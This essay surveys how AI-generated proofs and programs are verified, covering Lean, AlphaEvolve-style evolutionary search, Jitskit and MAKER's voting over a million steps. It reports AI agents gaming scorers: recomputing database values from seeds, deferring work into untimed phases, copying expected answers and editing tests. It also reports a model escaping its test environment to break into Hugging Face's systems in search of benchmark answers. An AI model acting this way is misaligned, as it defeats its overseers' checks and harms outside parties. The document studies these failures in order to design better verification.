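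They also tried Deep Think on the prompts behind five research papers to which Aletheia had contributed. Deep Think succeeded on three, with about the same amount of computing. It failed on all the prompts for the most impressive paper, which was about eigenweights, a kind of constant in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia had produced all of that paper's mathematics without human help, using techniques from a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who posed the problem. But the researchers had again picked cases in which Aletheia did well, and they stress that such cases are rare. Aletheia made no progress by itself on most of the research problems they tried.

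The benchmark results are fairer in this respect, since nobody chose the problems based on whether Aletheia could solve them. Aletheia scored higher than Deep Think on both benchmarks at every level of compute tested. On FutureMath Basic the gain was modest, at about eight points.

### Since early 2026

Three different base models produced the results above, so they don't all describe the same system.

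| Base model | Results |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Erdős problems, research papers |
| January 2026 | 93% on IMO-ProofBench, FutureMath Basic, First Proof run B |
| February 2026 | 95% on IMO-ProofBench, First Proof run A |

Feng and colleagues call the November model substantially weaker than the January one, so repeating the Erdős study even a few weeks later would probably have produced better results. A stronger generator would leave fewer unsolved problems on which the verifier could approve a wrong answer, but it wouldn't correct the misstated questions.

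In March 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous AI result that came close to the standard of the top five mathematics journals. Two months later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry (cited in *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The company has since published a collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (cited in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026).

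A team led from ETH Zurich also built an agent of this kind, *ProofCouncil* (2026), for open problems and entered it in the second round of First Proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes that round as a formal benchmark with four systems.

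## Proof checkers as verifiers: Lean

The verifiers in the last two sections checked proofs written in ordinary language and sometimes approved bad ones. Lean, a proof checker introduced in 2013, almost never approves a bad proof, but it can only check proofs written in its own formal language. A person or a model first has to translate both the theorem and the argument into that language.

### What Lean checks

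A formal proof includes every step, even those that mathematicians ordinarily leave for readers to fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Proving everything from the foundations each time would take far too many steps, so most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

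A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the finished proof follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems by the permitted rules. A model can produce the proof by guessing or searching at random, and the kernel will still reject it unless every step holds. An author can get around this check by writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof, in which case the file still compiles, or by adding an axiom that assumes the hard part. A program can search for both, so they do little harm as long as someone runs that search.

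The kernel can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that people found very few serious ones for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Users can protect themselves by running the same proof through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also wrote a formally verified checker, which Lean users used in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people worried that AI agents would exploit kernel bugs instead of proving what they were asked to, but Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to.

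For the formal statement, then, the false-accept rate is practically zero. As with checking a factorisation by multiplication, this removes the precision ceiling.

The true-accept rate is lower when the candidates are ordinary proofs. A correct argument fails if its translation into Lean is poor, or if it depends on a definition that nobody has added to the library. Checking a proof can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, produced in September 2026, was 13 million lines long. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes running out of memory while trying to compile it and needing a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

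### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean checks the proof of the formal statement, and cannot tell whether that statement is what its author meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, it states that

a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> ≠ c<sup>n</sup>

This looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement compiles anyway.

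This mistake is fairly harmless because it makes the statement false, so no proof of it will compile. Mistakes that make a statement easier are more dangerous. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022) records one in an example that OpenAI published, where a formula meant to define a function g named another function, f, instead. Stanislas Polu of OpenAI agreed that the typo made the problem much easier, and that the proof was still valid for the statement as written. A slip like this can give one function two incompatible definitions, and you can prove anything from contradictory assumptions.

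An expert can spot an error in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on a huge number of definitions. The Xena blog describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

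A proof is good evidence against only some errors in a theorem's statement. Suppose the theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the list omitted a group, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But the theorem would still be true if the list had an extra entry that didn't belong, so a proof would not reveal that error.

When a system makes many attempts at a problem, who writes the statement matters a great deal. Suppose a model translates the problem afresh for each attempt and gets the statement wrong 5% of the time. It proves half of the wrong versions, because they are easy, but only 1% of the right ones. Then only 28% of the proofs that Lean accepts are proofs of the intended theorem, and more attempts won't change that share. If a person instead writes a single statement in advance, with the same 5% risk of error, the system will eventually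 prove the intended theorem for 95% of the problems it can solve.

Intermediate lemmas need less care than the top-level claim. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) explains why, though for Rust programs and a checker other than Lean. An AI agent that writes specifications may write trivial ones, since these are easy to prove. But if people set the top-level claim and the agent writes only the internal specifications, it can't weaken that claim. The checker accepts the claim only if all the pieces together establish it, so a lemma that is too weak doesn't help the agent prove it.

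### Rethlas and Archon

In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that uses both a language model and Lean to check proofs. An agent called Rethlas writes a proof in ordinary language and checks it with a language model. A second agent, Archon, then translates the proof into Lean.

Rethlas has a generator and a verifier, which both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the main result. The generator can try small examples, look for counterexamples, search the literature or split the problem into subgoals. If all its plans fail, it starts a subagent for each plan, running them in parallel. If they fail too, it looks for what the failures have in common. The generator also has a search engine that finds theorems by meaning among 13.6 million statements from research papers. The verifier reads the proof in order and considers whether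 an unused assumption points to a missing argument. It also looks up each cited theorem to confirm that it exists and applies. This could catch errors like the one Aletheia made when it credited a real paper with a result that isn't in it. If the verifier finds a problem, the generator revises the proof.

The researchers gave Rethlas a question that the mathematician D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. It concerns Noetherian local rings, a standard object in commutative algebra, and their ideals, which are subsets that absorb multiplication by any element of the ring. Take a decreasing sequence of ideals A<sub>1</sub> ⊇ A<sub>2</sub> ⊇ … in a ring with maximal ideal m. The ring is quasi-complete if, for every such sequence and every k, some A<sub>s</sub> satisfies

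A<sub>s</sub> ⊆ (A<sub>1</sub> ∩ A<sub>2</sub> ∩ …) + m<sup>k</sup>

It is weakly quasi-complete if this holds for all sequences whose intersection is zero. Anderson asked whether the weak property implies the full one.

Rethlas found a counterexample in about 45 minutes. It first noted that every quotient of a quasi-complete ring is weakly quasi-complete, so it only needed to find a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that isn't. It then drafted three plans. Two failed, but while working on them it came across a theorem by Jensen about which rings can be completions of certain other rings. The researchers think someone outside the specialty would have had great difficulty connecting this theorem to the problem. Rethlas applied the theorem to the ring ℂx, y, z/(x² − yz) to get the counterexample. Its verifier approved the proof, which still left out some small details that Lean requires.

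Archon, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Code, splits the formalisation between two subagents. The Lean Agent sets up the files, writes the definitions and theorem statements, and puts "sorry" wherever a proof is missing. It then tries to replace these placeholders one by one, and when it gets stuck, it reports to the Plan Agent, which starts from a fresh context and sets a new task. The researchers separated the two because an agent whose context was full of its own failed attempts tended to give up on hard lemmas. They later added a Review Agent, which summarises recent sessions so that the others don't keep retrying approaches that have already failed.

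The finished project has 19,448 lines of Lean and took about 80 hours of agent running time. It used roughly 70% of a week's quota on each of three $200-a-month subscriptions. The researchers estimate that an expert writes 150 to 250 lines a day, so the same amount of code would take one expert 78 to 130 working days.

Besides translating Rethlas's proof into Lean, Archon filled gaps in the argument, found errors in its own approach and reorganised the project. Where Mathlib lacked some definitions, it found other proofs that didn't need them. So the Lean check establishes that the theorem is true, but not that every line of Rethlas's original proof was right.

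People chose the problem, downloaded paywalled papers and reviewed a short version of the formal statement, but they didn't have to supply any mathematics. A program called Comparator confirmed that Archon's theorem matched that statement and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. In a separate test, the researchers copied the project at a point where three proofs were still missing and gave Archon a human-written outline for one copy. Archon finished that copy in 2 hours 12 minutes and the other in 3 hours 43 minutes. It didn't follow the outline's suggested route, but it used some of the intermediate results. There was only one run of each kind, so the amount of time saved is very uncertain.

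Archon had earlier formalised OpenAI's answers to Problems 4 and 6 of First Proof, two problems that Aletheia had left unanswered. Archon needed no help with Problem 6 and a one-sentence hint for Problem 4. Ju and colleagues chose these problems partly because Mathlib already covered enough of the background, so other research problems may be harder to formalise.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has released results with and without formal proofs. The first collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came with a Lean proof for every result. Among other results, the model proved that non-sofic groups exist, settling a central open question in group theory, and disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture. Finding the ten arguments cost about $2,000 in tokens in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised each argument.

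The release of 6 October 2026 was much larger and less uniform. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. This suggests that roughly one problem in eleven led to something worth publishing, though not always a full solution. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also promised Lean code for "many of the proofs", with more to follow.

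OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. Xena notes that none had been formalised.

The three withdrawals are almost no statistical evidence of Lean's value. They come from a single error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error in a random manuscript would probably have been in one of those anyway. The better reason to trust the formalised results is that Lean's kernel rejects a proof with a wrong sign at a crucial step. Because attempts to formalise a wrong proof fail, the manuscripts without Lean code probably contain more than their share of errors. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the repository's warning that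 "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Reports give very different figures for how much of the release Lean has checked, because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 45% of 722, or roughly 325 | Manuscripts with some Lean code |
| 290 | Theorems with Lean code |
| About 252 | Theorems among those 290 whose code at least states the paper's main result |
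| 162 | Reported as manuscripts verified in Lean, but possibly groups of results |

The first three figures come from Xena in November, the third by subtraction. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The figure of 162 appeared in Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), on a French news site, two days after the release. It may be a count of groups, since 162 is 44% of 372 and *OpenAI Math Collection* applies its Lean label to whole groups, even those with several papers. Or OpenAI may have added more code by November.

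The third figure is the most useful for a reader who wants to rely on a headline result. Someone still has to compare each formal statement with the paper and compile the code. Xena reports no reason to expect problems, but notes that many of the papers have not yet been fully checked.

### Signal's compiled code

The same method works for software, where the theorem is a claim about what a program does. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied it to libsignal, the library behind the encrypted messenger Signal. In their system at Google DeepMind, an agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance, and a team of prover agents work on their own. The system keeps a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the human-approved specification and accepts it.

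The proofs are about the compiled program, which is the set of instructions the processor runs, because a proof about the source code would not rule out errors introduced by the compiler. The researchers therefore needed a formal description of what each instruction does on AArch64, a common type of processor. People have to trust this description and the specifications, which together come to about 26,000 lines. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, 250 times as much. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a figure of over three million, and the reason for the difference is not obvious.

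The agents proved four main properties:

- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that two users agree on when they start a conversation.
- Authentication: the users are really talking to each other.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the users have exchanged new keys.

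These properties cover one-to-one conversations. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the researchers verified a small program built to use those parts of the library, not all of libsignal. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists what the proofs leave out, including group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret from physical traces such as how long a computation takes.

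The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the system proved this version insecure in both cases. This is a useful test of the specification as well as the agents, because a specification weak enough for any program to meet would have accepted the buggy versions too. But two known bugs are a small sample, and they can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought to include.

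### Has the bottleneck moved?

Enthusiasts argue that Lean removes the main obstacle to trusting new mathematics, which is that no researcher can personally check every result. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". With Lean, mathematicians can build on the work of people they have never met. This was always possible in principle, but formal proofs used to be extremely slow to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 26 times as long and took 11 days.

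Others think faster proofs make definitions and statements a bigger problem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean experts welcome large-scale formalisation but oppose calls to do it as quickly as possible. They expect a rushed effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. For example, a subtly wrong definition in a shared library would change the meaning of every later theorem that used it, and Lean would still accept the proofs.

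Both positions are partly right, because the remaining human work is much smaller but harder to delegate. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read Signal's 26,000 trusted lines in 130 hours, while the 6.5 million lines of proof would take more than 15 years of full-time work. In mathematics the saving can be even larger, since a definition in Mathlib only needs a careful review once. But for a new area of mathematics or a new kind of software, someone has to write thousands of lines and decide whether they capture what people care about. Another model can help, for instance by proving that the definitions give the expected answers in familiar cases, but it can make the same errors as any other LLM judge when judging whether the specification is complete.

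## Programs improved against a score: AlphaEvolve

A proof is finished once Lean accepts it, but engineering problems often have no such endpoint, because a faster scheduler or a smaller circuit is nearly always possible. For these problems, the verifier can be a scorer, a program that runs each candidate and returns a number. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly to raise that number.

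AlphaEvolve's predecessor was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024). FunSearch evolved one short function at a time and found larger cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known.

### The loop

The user supplies a scorer, a description of the problem in ordinary language and an initial program, which *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes as typically naive and unoptimised. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

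1. It draws a few programs from its database, favouring those with good scores.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs and the user's instructions.
3. A language model proposes changes to one of the programs.
4. The scorer runs the changed program and scores it.
5. If the program is correct and ranks near the top, it joins the database, where later rounds can build on it. Otherwise, the system discards it.

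If the system kept only the highest-scoring programs, the database would soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two techniques that preserve variety. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by traits such as length or complexity and keeps the best one in each cell, so a short program doesn't have to outscore a long one to be kept. Island models evolve several populations separately and occasionally move programs between them.

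In best-of-N, every candidate starts from the same place. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve instead creates new candidates by mutating the better programs found so far. Suppose a good solution needs three changes, each building on the last, and the model has a 1% chance of making the right change at each stage. A single candidate contains all three about once in a million attempts. A system that keeps each useful change as it appears needs about 300 attempts on average. This works only if each change raises the score by itself, because if the changes help only in combination, the system has no partial progress to keep.

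### Results and ablations

The best-known result in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. The saving compounds when the method is applied recursively to larger matrices, so the number of multiplications for n × n matrices grows like n<sup>2.792</sup> instead of n<sup>2.807</sup>. A program can check a method like this exactly by multiplying out the formulas, so the scorer makes no false accepts for the generator to exploit.

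AlphaEvolve also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A simulator scored the rule on records of past workloads. Google deployed the rule and found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle. In a third result, AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication kernel, a low-level routine used in training Gemini, by an average of 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

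The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time on two mathematical problems, and every reduced version did worse than the full system. One version had no evolution and gave the model the same initial program every time. Others left background information out of the prompt, kept the instructions fixed, restricted which parts of the code the model could change, or used only a small model. The version without evolution is the closest to best-of-N, so its weaker results are direct evidence that building on earlier candidates helps. Because the experiment covered only two problems, both mathematical, it is weak evidence of how much each part matters for engineering code.

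Other groups have since built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks using models anyone can download. AdaEvolve shifts effort towards the lines of search that are improving fastest, and Engram starts each stretch of work in a fresh context with a summary of earlier findings. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) cite gains of 12 to 60% for AdaEvolve over the best human programs on four tasks in computer systems, but those gains are on the same workloads that guided the search.

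### How a rare flaw takes over

Selection favours any program that scores higher, even one that does so by exploiting a mistake in the scorer. Suppose one program in 1,000 exploits such a mistake, and its inflated score lets it survive a round 60% of the time, compared with 20% for other programs. Survival multiplies the odds as a judge's acceptance does, but here it triples the odds that a program is flawed.

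Filtering once would raise the share of flawed programs from 0.1% to 0.3%, which hardly matters. In an evolving population, the survivors' descendants inherit the flaw, so the odds that a program is flawed triple every round.

| Rounds of selection | Share of flawed programs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 7 | 69% |
| 10 | 98% |

This example understates the risk, because it assumes that no other program acquires the flaw along the way. Best-of-N can also select a flawed program when it takes the top score from a very large sample, but the flaw has to arise independently in each candidate, whereas evolution needs to produce it only once. Evolution can also build an exploit in small steps, just as it builds a real improvement. Keeping the database varied preserves some programs without the flaw, but the user normally takes the program with the highest score.

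Feedback in the prompts can add to the pressure. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues at Berkeley, 2026) points out that every error message, benchmark score and review comment gives an agent more information about what the scorer rewards. When the agent uses this feedback to write the next version, the scorer both guides the search and judges its result.

### The database that recomputed its contents

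Some of the same researchers had already seen this happen. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026) describes Jitskit, in which coding agents write a complete key-value store for a particular workload. A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. Jitskit revises one design instead of evolving a population, but each version still builds on earlier changes that raised the score.

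In an early run, after about 12 rounds without progress, the number of operations per second jumped roughly sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handled reads. The test data came from YCSB, a standard benchmark that computes each value from its key and a small seed. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read.

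Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells this as an agent that had stopped storing data, though more precisely it had stopped storing the values. Jitskit's main experiments used 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes. The seeds for that many values would take only 4 gigabytes, so they would fit in memory even where the values would have to spill onto a much slower disk.

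In the correctness tests, the bytes returned for each key always matched the bytes last written. But the program would have failed with almost any real data, because a customer's address, for example, can't be computed from a customer number. Krentsel and colleagues identify two gaps in the evaluation. The requirements didn't include preserving whatever values users supply, and the test environment contained only predictable values. In another of their examples, an optimiser improved a load-balancing score by sending no work to some parts of a model.

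Similar cases arose when Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same underlying model and number of rounds as Jitskit but without Jitskit's other agents. On a set of photo requests from Tencent, Claude Code saved only a prefix for each key and recomputed the rest. On another workload, it postponed part of the work until a validation phase that the benchmark didn't time.

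*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints that would guide it to valid solutions. Such constraints can be easy to overlook, just as people rarely think to write down that a database must store data.

### Hidden tests

One remedy is to keep some tests out of the optimisation loop. Luu's *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text-search engine against a public benchmark. The engine badly overfitted that benchmark until its developers warned the agent that they had another one in reserve. The agent then made its optimisations more general, and performance on the reserved benchmark became passable. This is one anecdote, and the warning may have mattered as much as the tests.

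Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found less benefit from hidden tests. They gave agents programming problems in a setting where it was easy to cheat, for example by copying expected answers into the code or editing the test files. They hid 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. An LLM judge detected clear cases of cheating very well, and the hidden tests added little. One probable reason is that an agent that didn't cheat can also fail hidden tests because of a bug, so a failure doesn't prove cheating.

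Hidden tests that used more values from the same generator would not have exposed the database either. Hidden tests need to differ from the visible ones in whatever the program exploits. Liu and colleagues recommend using values that contain fresh hidden randomness in every run, and adding tests that restart the database or put its memory under pressure.

The hidden answers must also be inaccessible to the model. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Krentsel and colleagues report that the model was looking for the benchmark's solutions.

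### Several scores

When a scorer measures only speed, a program can raise its score while getting worse in other ways. Zhou and colleagues looked for this problem in 30 programs that OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram had evolved for five systems tasks. Their tool, AIChilles, searches for valid inputs on which the evolved program does worse than the human-written original. It found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 6 in answer quality, and 7 that caused crashes or invalid results. One program crashed because it tried to fill 20 places from a list that could contain only eight items.

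The researchers then tried two remedies with AdaEvolve. They either warned the model in its prompt about all four kinds of weakness, or ran AIChilles on every candidate and heavily penalised any that failed. The table shows the change in score relative to the human-written program, calculated from their results.

| Task | Original loop | Warnings in the prompt | AIChilles in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
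| Transaction scheduling | +50% | +17% | +4% |
| Placing models on processors | +20% | +11% | 0% |
| Balancing load within a model | +12% | +9% | +21% |
| Ordering data for reuse | +5% | +6% | +3% |
| Transferring data between clouds | −0.1% | −0.1% | −0.1% |

With warnings alone, AIChilles still found weaknesses in the programs for all five tasks. It found none when it was part of the loop, but most of the gains shrank or disappeared. Load balancing was an exception, so checking doesn't always reduce performance, though a difference between single scores could be due to chance.

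The clean result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because AIChilles both selected the programs and graded them. Weaknesses that it tends to miss could have survived, and repeated selection would favour programs that have them. A formal proof is a stronger check where one is feasible. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program that agents optimise. After each change, Lean rechecks that decompression restores the original data.

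Jitskit adds new checks as it runs. Its auditor, another language model agent, periodically reads the code for signs of cheating and writes tests to block what it finds. In one run, the database used each key directly as a position in a list, which worked only because the keys in the test data were consecutive whole numbers. The auditor's test scrambled the keys, and fixing the design reduced its speed by 17%. Another shortcut, which a person reading the code would probably have missed, returned corrupted data about once in 225 million reads.

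Krentsel and colleagues doubt that adding AI reviewers is enough, since reviewers who read the same incomplete requirements may miss the same omissions. The auditor shows that a reviewer can sometimes fill these gaps from general knowledge. It apparently drew on a fact familiar to any database expert, that keys aren't always consecutive numbers. But a reviewer can't use general knowledge to find out what a particular company wants if the company never wrote it down.

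### Re-measurement and human review

An independent measurement can show that a score is misleading even if all the program's answers are correct. *The engine knew the row numbers* (Foma, 2026) describes how the database researcher Thomas Neumann examined GenDB-V, a system whose agents write database engines and formally verify them. Its developers reported speedups of 22 to 61 times over established databases, including Neumann's Umbra.

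Neumann calculated that the queries in one standard benchmark read about 15 gigabytes of data, which takes about 280 milliseconds to move through memory on his machine. Umbra answered all of them in about 540 milliseconds, so an engine that read the same data could be at most about twice as fast. Most of the reported gain came from structures the engine built for individual queries while loading the data, such as a list of suppliers already sorted for one of them. Google's measurement of its scheduling rule after deployment similarly checks a simulator, although Google made the measurement itself.

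Human review caught the database that recomputed its values, but only because a sixfold jump looked suspicious. A shortcut that gained 5% might not have prompted anyone to read the code. Evolved code can also be much harder to review. For placing models on processors, the human-written program had 45 lines and Engram's had 456.

Liu and colleagues audited the databases Jitskit had produced and found problems that its tests had missed. The performance benchmark ran for only 30 seconds, so none of the designs reclaimed space from old data, and several would eventually shut down when they reached a fixed limit. One silently discarded new data if it couldn't find a free place within 64 tries, which "should be extremely rare" according to a comment in its code.

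## Checking every step of a long chain

AlphaEvolve can discard a bad change and continue from an earlier program. Many long tasks don't allow this, because each step builds on the last and nothing signals when a step is wrong.

If a task has s steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p<sup>s</sup>. At 99.8% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 82% of the time, a 1,000-step task 13.5% of the time, and a 10,000-step task about twice in a billion attempts. For a million steps, the probability is around 10<sup>−869</sup>.

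Better models help, since halving the per-step error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that seemingly small gains in single-step accuracy can therefore let a model finish much longer tasks. But to finish a million steps 99% of the time, a model would need an error rate of about one in 100 million.

Real errors aren't independent. The same paper found that a model is more likely to make mistakes when its earlier output contains some. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites work in which failures cluster at one stage of a task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, although in principle they could.

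### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed 1,048,575 steps in a row correctly. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 moves. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, the company behind MAKER, mentions an Apple study in which leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

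MAKER uses a separate model call for every move. The call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next call. Each call leaves out the rest of the history, so a long record of earlier work can't confuse the model.

The system throws away any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, for example by leaving a disk out of the new position. The researchers first used a program that repaired malformed answers, but dropped it because bad formatting often went with confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

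Long answers are rare, so discarding them barely changes the average error rate, but it does reduce the number of steps that go wrong repeatedly. If errors were independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. The researchers found many more such steps when they included long and repaired answers, and discarding those answers removed some of them.

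From the answers that remain, MAKER takes votes on each move until one answer has k more votes than any other.

### How large a lead is enough

The chance that the right answer wins has a simple formula if we assume the worst case, where all wrong answers to a step are the same. Each vote then goes to the right answer with probability p and to the wrong one with probability 1 − p.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, and its probability is p<sup>w+k</sup>(1 − p)<sup>w</sup>. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p<sup>w</sup>(1 − p)<sup>w+k</sup>. The first is (p / (1 − p))<sup>k</sup> times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Since every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, the overall odds that the right answer wins are also (p / (1 −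 p))<sup>k</sup>. As a probability, this is

P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)<sup>k</sup>)

and for a chain of s steps

P(chain is right) = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)<sup>k</sup>)<sup>−s</sup>

With p = 0.998, the odds that a single vote is correct are 499 to 1, and each extra vote of lead multiplies those odds by 499.

| Required lead (k) | Errors per step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
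|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | about 10<sup>−912</sup> |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% |

This is why k grows so slowly. Adding one to k makes errors 499 times rarer, so the chain can be 499 times as long with the same reliability. To finish s steps with probability T, the system needs a lead of about

k = ln(s / ln(1 / T)) / ln(p / (1 − p))

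rounded up, which grows with the logarithm of s. A less accurate model needs a larger lead. To finish the million moves 95% of the time, k has to be 3 at p = 0.998, 8 at p = 0.9 and 42 at p = 0.6. If p is below one half, no lead is large enough, because voting then favours the wrong answer.

When the model is nearly always right, reaching a lead of three takes few extra votes, because the first three usually agree. The expected number of votes per move is about k / (2p − 1), or 3.01, so the whole puzzle takes a little over three million valid answers.

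Voting on longer stretches would be far less efficient, because a vote counts for the right answer only if every move in it is right. At the same error rate, 13.5% of answers covering 1,000 moves would be flawless, compared with about one in 500 million answers covering 10,000 moves.

### What the puzzle supplies

The researchers measured several models' error rates on a sample of moves and used the formulas to project the cost of a full run. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. The full run had no errors. Nearly all moves needed only a few votes, but one needed 18.

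In some of the published samples for that move, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk for the top one, and made the same illegal move each time. It recorded the moved disk at one end of the list in some samples and at the other end in others, so MAKER split the votes for the illegal move between two different answers. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples. A few lines of code could have rejected the illegal move, but the study was about how far language models can get without such help.

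The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well, partly because the task already divides naturally into moves and the prompt explains how to choose each one. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move with another disk.

There is also exactly one right next move under this strategy, so correct votes all match, and the researchers could measure p in advance by comparing answers with the known solution. Two programmers asked for the next change to a piece of software would rarely write the same code, so correct answers would split the vote unless another model judged which were equivalent.

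Finally, the errors mostly didn't recur. In two test runs over the same 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. But the sample covered only 1% of the puzzle, and a single bad step is enough to ruin a chain. Suppose the model gives the right answer to one move 30% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 70%. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right one wins 7% of the time, so the chance of finishing the puzzle drops from 99% to 7%. Raising the required lead to six reduces that chance to 0.6%.

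### Steps a model keeps getting wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row and must swap sides by sliding and jumping. The swap takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 15 checkers a side need only 255. The prompt again contained the best strategy. The table gives the share of runs that GPT-5.2 completed without an error.

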